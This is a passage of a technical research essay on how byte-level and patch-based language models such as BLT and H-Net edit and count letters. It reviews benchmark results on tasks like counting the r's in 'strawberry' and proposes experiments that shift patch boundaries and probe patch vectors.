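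The Chinese results suggest that unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation either. Llama 3.3 knows Chinese far better than Amharic, yet it edits Chinese characters almost as well. Its Chinese tokens usually match the characters it has to edit, but Chinese words in the test also average only about 1.5 characters, which makes the edits easier than in English. The Amharic results are therefore good evidence that a model without patches can edit characters made of several bytes, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from using bytes.

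### Other flat models

In early tests, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned ByT5 and its subword counterpart, mT5, on three tasks that depend on spelling, including writing a word in another script and converting spelling into pronunciation. ByT5 did much better. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) compared how well several models spell words and also found ByT5 far better than its subword counterparts. ByT5's encoder, the part that reads the input, retained much more information about characters than the encoder of T5, a subword model. There appear to be no published character tests of EvaByte, a model without patches that has 6.5 billion parameters.

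The most informative failures come from a flat byte model that Zhang and colleagues converted from a 27-billion-parameter subword model. They trained it on dictionary entries, conversations, programming sessions and encyclopedia articles, and report no CUTE-style exercises in the training data. The table shows its scores on CUTE's letter tasks when it answers without writing out its reasoning.

| Letter task | Original subword model | Flat byte model |
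|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Containment | 83.8 | 94.0 |
| Deletion | 67.5 | 82.8 |
| Substitution | 37.2 | 71.2 |
| Insertion | 21.2 | 44.2 |
| Swapping | 11.0 | 22.5 |

The byte model outperforms the original on every task the original hadn't already mastered, but it still gets most letter insertions and swaps wrong. It edits the words in a sentence correctly more than 90% of the time, so it can generally follow the instructions. Patches can't be causing the letter errors, because every layer receives a separate vector for each letter.

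BLT has a similar pattern of scores, so its low scores on insertion and swapping are weak evidence against patches. The much smaller flat models of Wang and colleagues score above 99% on the same tasks after training on them, which suggests that the converted model scores low mainly because it lacks that training. It may also score low because most of its weights come from a model trained only on tokens.

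On the same edits in Chinese in *EXECUTE*, the converted model scored 99.5% for insertion and 91.5% for swapping, compared with 65.5% and 48.5% for the original model. The gain is surprising because the byte model has to keep the three bytes of each character together, but it evidently learned to do so. When Zhang and colleagues had it copy a list of 12,126 Chinese characters twice, it made one mistake.

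Writing out its reasoning first helps the original model more than the byte model. The byte model's lead on the CUTE average shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.8, with the byte model at 91.2% and the original at 89.4%. A subword model can use the extra text to break a word into letters before editing it. The byte model sometimes never finishes its reasoning. This happened on 53 of 100 questions about which word is closer in spelling to another, and its accuracy there was 48%, compared with 67% for the original.

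The conversion also damaged some of the model's knowledge about characters. When the model answered without written reasoning, its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 57.5% at choosing a Chinese character with the same pronunciation as another, and from 63.0% to 47.0% at giving a character's stroke count. A character's bytes don't indicate its sound or strokes, so the model has to learn these separately. Zhang and colleagues believe it had to relearn them for the new three-byte sequences and only partly did so.

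Writing one byte at a time can also cause errors that a subword model rarely makes. When a byte model picks randomly among likely options, it makes three choices to write a three-byte character instead of one. In pilot versions of the converted model, a wrong second or third byte occasionally turned a multiplication sign into a geometric symbol. Software can block bytes that don't form a character while the model is writing, but it can't detect when a valid character is the wrong one.

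## Letter counting and errors at patch boundaries

No hierarchical byte model appears to have a published letter-counting score, and no study appears to sort letter errors by their distance from a patch boundary. The closest evidence comes from a test that mixes counting with other letter tasks, and from an experiment in which moving the patch boundaries changed how well the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) copied numbers.

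### What researchers have measured

Pagnoni and colleagues tested BLT's letter skills with CUTE, which has no counting task, so their results don't show whether BLT counts letters better than a subword model. Press coverage still suggested that BLT solves the counting problem. The Decoder's *Meta's new LLM architecture tackles fundamental flaw* says current models miscount letters, such as the n's in "mayonnaise", and presents BLT as the solution. InfoQ (2025) also mentions trouble with counting letters in its report on BLT.

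After fine-tuning, Maliyawala and Lisal's four-byte patch model beat its subword counterpart on average across twelve tasks, including counting. They don't report scores for individual tasks, so the lead could come from other tasks, such as reversing words. Even a separate counting score would be imprecise, because each task has only 50 questions, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Maliyawala and Lisal suggest that counting suits byte-level input better than tokens, but they call this an untested hypothesis.

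The closest result on where errors fall within a patch is Yu and colleagues' plot for MegaByte, which covers only the prediction of ordinary text.

Vera Zúñiga studied a different kind of error, in which a released one-stage H-Net mispredicts calculated results in worked maths solutions. A patch always started either at the first digit of a result or at the space before it. H-Net predicted 36.6% of the results correctly when the patch started at the digit and 51.2% when it started at the space. The boundary may not have caused this difference, because H-Net's router chose where to put the boundaries and may have treated harder numbers differently. In BLT, forcing a patch to start at such results raised accuracy.

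### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

Suppose a model with four-byte patches has to count letters through its global model alone. If "strawberry" begins at a patch boundary, the patches are "stra", "wber" and "ry", each containing one r. A leading space changes them to " str", "awbe" and "rry", which contain one, zero and two. To answer correctly, the global model has to recover the number of r's in each patch from its vector and add the counts.

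This can go wrong in several ways. A patch vector might lose a letter, or it might record that a patch contains an r but not how many. The vectors might also hold the right counts, but the global model might fail to add them, for example by outputting the largest count. The table shows the answer each fault would produce. Underscores stand for neighbouring bytes, none of which is an r, and the last row treats the whole word as one patch.

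| Patches | r's in each patch | First r lost | Repeats missed | Largest count reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stra, wber, ry\_\_ | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| \_str, awbe, rry\_ | 1, 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| \_\_st, rawb, erry | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| \_\_\_s, traw, berr, y\_\_\_ | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| strawberry | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the three middle rows, every fault gives the answer 2, so we can't tell from a wrong answer which fault caused it. In the first row, a model that misses repeats still correctly answers 3, because no patch there contains more than one r. We can tell the faults apart only by comparing answers across different boundaries.

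Adding the counts is not straightforward because attention computes weighted averages, not sums. If the global model attends equally to all the patches of the word, the average count is 1 in each of the first three rows but 0.75 in the fourth, where the same letters are spread over four patches. To recover the total, the model also needs the number of patches. A flat byte model has the same problem with letters, since three r's among ten letters give an average of 0.3 per letter.

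Language models can learn to do similar sums. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a subword model made by Anthropic, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model needs the number of characters already on the current line, but it receives only tokens. They found that it adds up token lengths to keep a running character count. A patch-based model could in principle add up r's in the same way. But each token has only one length, while a question could be about any letter, so the patch vectors would have to provide many separate counts.

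BLT may not need any of this, because its local decoder could count the letters without the patch vectors.

### Why tokenized models miscount

If tokens cause miscounts by hiding letters, we might expect more errors when a token contains more letters. To test this, *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters and asked seven subword models to count a given letter, count the different letters in a word, or give the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. (Maliyawala and Lisal use the same name for a much smaller test.)

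Counting a given letter was the easiest task. The models averaged 77.3% accuracy on it, and GPT-4o reached 89.5%. They found the last occurrence of a letter only 32.4% of the time. The table shows the correlation between correct answers and properties of the word, averaged over the seven models. A negative number means accuracy fell as the property increased.

| Task | Word length | Correct answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token containing the letter |
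|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.05 | – |
| Count different letters | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.14 | – |
| Find first occurrence | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find last occurrence | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

When the models counted a given letter, their accuracy depended most on how often the letter occurred and hardly at all on the number of tokens. Token length mattered more when they had to find a letter's position. In GPT-4o, the best model, token length had the strongest correlation with accuracy on both position tasks (−0.25 and −0.26). Uzan and Pinter conclude that longer tokens obscure where letters are. If patches behave like tokens, longer patches might lower accuracy more on questions about position than on questions about counts.

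These results don't rule out tokenization as a cause of miscounts. Every model in the study uses tokens, so the correlations show whether it matters how a word is split, but not whether the models would count better if they received individual letters instead. A word's letters might be equally hard to access in one long token and in three short ones.

Datta and colleagues found a clearer effect of the number of tokens, but not in the direction the simple explanation predicts. Their models counted letters worse in words with more tokens, although each token then contains fewer letters. The models could have trouble adding counts across tokens, or this could be an effect of word length, since longer words usually have more tokens. Their models also miscounted vowels more often than consonants, and letters at the start or end of a word more often than letters in the middle.

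*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the effects of word length and token count in a task where models have to produce words that meet spelling constraints. Across 2,007 words, longer words had lower success rates even after correcting for token count (a correlation of −0.45). After correcting for length, token count had little effect (−0.11), and almost none among the Qwen models (−0.004), whose tokenizer supplied the counts. Although the task isn't counting, the result is another reason to match words for length before attributing errors to the way a model groups letters.

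A model can answer a familiar letter-counting question correctly and still count letters badly. Rabe and colleagues found in November 2025 that leading models could count the r's in "strawberry" when asked directly, but that adding an extra r and a stray parenthesis made Gemini answer wrongly. They also present signs that developers had trained recent models on this question. A hierarchical model's answer about "strawberry" would therefore be little evidence of whether it can count letters, and a test should use less famous words and some invented ones.

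### Limits on counting in transformers

A transformer can also miscount items that it sees separately. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) proves a lower bound on the error when a model has to count how often an item occurs in a sequence. For some sequence of N + 1 items, the error is at least

N/2 − (H · K₁ · K₂)ᴸ · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads per layer, and R the maximum size of the embeddings. K₁ and K₂ limit how strongly the attention and feed-forward modules can amplify differences between their inputs. The vocabulary contains m items, and each embedding has d numbers. If m grows while d stays fixed, the subtracted term shrinks and the guaranteed error approaches N/2. To keep the error low, d has to grow with the logarithm of m.

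The bound is of little use for short words. For a ten-letter word, N/2 is about 5. With 256 byte values and embeddings of 1,280 numbers, as in the 8B version of BLT, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.0043, so the subtracted term is roughly 230 times (H · K₁ · K₂)ᴸ · R. Unless that product is tiny, the bound falls below zero and allows perfect counting. The theorem is more relevant to long sequences and large vocabularies, so it can't explain why a model finds two r's in "strawberry".

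The number of layers in a transformer also limits its counting. As *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) explains, people usually count larger numbers by updating a running total with each item. A transformer can perform only a fixed number of steps in a row before it produces its next output, because each layer runs once. It can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, since each intermediate total becomes input for the next step.

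Counting three letters takes few steps, and a model might recognize small totals without counting one by one, as people do. But a model that has to answer immediately still needs a way to combine information about the letters within its layers. If a hierarchical model answers wrongly when it responds immediately but correctly after spelling out the word, the letters might have been hard to recover from its patch vectors, or the model might have needed more steps. Testing a flat byte model on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

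### Moving boundaries in BLT

One experiment has shown that patch boundaries can affect how accurately a model reproduces characters. Vera Zúñiga inserted a random ticket number into a maths solution and repeated it near the end. The released 1B version of BLT had to predict the second occurrence, given the correct preceding text. Entropy patching placed the boundaries as usual in one condition, while in the other no patch could start anywhere in the repeated number. The table shows the percentage of exact copies.

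| Repeated string | Usual boundaries | No patch starts in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 13.5 | 88.3 |
| Four digits, with patches starting at only about 10% of bytes | 55.2 | 69.7 |
| Six digits | 43.0 | 97.0 |
| Letters and digits, such as "QX7-4821" | 66.0 | 94.0 |

The text and the model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the boundaries must have caused the difference. Copying improved when the number had no boundaries of its own and became part of a longer patch, which is the opposite of what we would expect if longer patches simply hid more characters.

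Vera Zúñiga did not establish the reason. The local decoder may copy well by attending to the earlier digits, and the start of a new patch may interfere by giving the decoder a new global output that makes different digits more likely. This would fit with information about exact characters mostly bypassing the global model.

The result may not extend to ordinary words. Vera Zúñiga left letter-only codes out of the main test because they did not show the problem, and all the ticket numbers appeared in the same sentence template. In Vera Zúñiga's earlier experiment on repeated names in Python code, forcing a patch to start at each name raised accuracy slightly, from 81.7% to 83.1%.

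Boundaries had the opposite effect on calculated numbers. In the maths solutions, with patches starting at about 10% of bytes, a patch start made predictions of calculated results 3.13 bits better on average, but predictions of copied ticket numbers 1.33 bits worse. Counting letters combines both kinds of work, because the model has to read exact characters and then produce a number that doesn't appear in the text, so we can't predict from these results whether more boundaries would help or hurt.

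### A test that shifts only the boundaries

A decisive test would keep the word and question fixed and change only where the patches begin. This test can be run on the released BLT, because a public conversion of the model accepts a list of patch lengths along with the text.

For "strawberry", one could compare the split "strawber" and "ry" with the split "st" and "rawberry". Both have one boundary and patches of eight and two bytes. In the first, the boundary separates the last r from the other two, so the global model would have to add counts from two patches. In the second, all three r's are in the same patch, so that patch's vector has to record the repeats. Across many words of different lengths and letter counts, the order of the long and short patches would balance out. About 2,000 words would reduce the sampling error of each score to roughly one percentage point.

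Words that contain the letter only once would show where errors happen, because if a model finds no r in "planetary", we know which letter it missed. Researchers could then move the boundary through the word, from "pla" and "netary" to "planeta" and "ry", and plot the errors against the boundary's distance from the r.

Asking models to count distinct letters would add another check. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tests models on the number of distinct characters in "strawberry" (eight) as well as the number of r's. Counting distinct characters doesn't require a patch vector to record repeats within the patch, but it does require the global model to detect when two patches contain the same letter.

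The boundary before the answer also needs to stay fixed, because BLT's accuracy on calculated numbers depends heavily on it. Entropy patching might not put a boundary there, even at BLT's normal rate. If the entropy model splits its probability equally among 1, 2 and 3, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. That is below the 1.90-bit threshold at which BLT started a patch at 25% of bytes in Vera Zúñiga's maths texts.

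An unfamiliar arrangement of patches could also cause errors by itself. When Vera Zúñiga trained small models with one patching rule and then switched them to entropy patching, their accuracy on final answers fell from about 74% to zero. Training the model further with boundaries in random places would therefore help before a boundary-shifting test. Such training doesn't necessarily remove a real effect of boundaries. Even after BLT was trained with few patches, its accuracy on calculated results was 32.9% with entropy patching, compared with 62.7% when a patch started after every "=".

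The flat and fixed-patch models in *Scratchpad Patching* would make suitable pairs for the control because they share their training data. Adding one to three bytes at the start of the prompt is the simplest way to shift the patch boundaries in a fixed-patch model. Running the same prompts on the flat model would test whether the added bytes affect the results for reasons unrelated to patches.

### Probing and swapping patch vectors

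Counting scores alone can't show which part of the model fails. A probe could predict the number of r's in each patch from the patch's vector, both before the global model and after each of the global model's layers. It would need about equal numbers of patches with no, one and two r's, because most patches contain none and the probe could otherwise do well by always predicting zero. The test should also include words whose neighbouring patches contain different numbers of r's, since BLT's n-grams can carry information about letters across a patch boundary.

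Researchers could test whether the global model uses these counts by swapping patch vectors, as suggested earlier for spelling. With a leading space, "strawberry" ends in the patch "rry\_", while "laundry" without a leading space is split into "laun" and "dry\_". Replacing the vector for "rry\_" with the one for "dry\_" removes one r from the global model's input. If the global model adds up the patch counts, its count for "strawberry" should fall from 3 to 2. The reverse swap should raise the count for "laundry" from 1 to 2. If both counts change as predicted, general damage from the swap is unlikely to be the cause.

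A more precise intervention would remove only the part of the vector that encodes the count. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports an experiment of this kind on a small transformer trained to predict line breaks. Removing the character count from the model's internal vectors had no effect early in training, but the effect grew as the model developed a representation of the count. A patch-based model might also start to use letter counts only after enough training, so it would be worth testing at several stages.

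The table lists the main possible results and their most likely explanations.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The flat model makes as many errors on the same words | Counting itself is difficult, or the models lack practice |
| The hierarchical model makes more errors, wherever the boundaries fall | It has too few byte-level layers, or its patch vectors lose letters regardless of position |
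| Errors increase when the target letters share a patch | The patch vectors miss repeats |
| Errors increase when a boundary separates the target letters | The global model fails to add the counts |
| Errors increase as a boundary gets closer to a single target letter | The boundary interferes with reading nearby letters |
| The probe finds the counts, but swapping vectors doesn't change the answer | The global model retains the counts, but the answer comes from the byte-level layers |
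| The answer changes with the swapped vector as predicted | The global model counts letters from its patch vectors |
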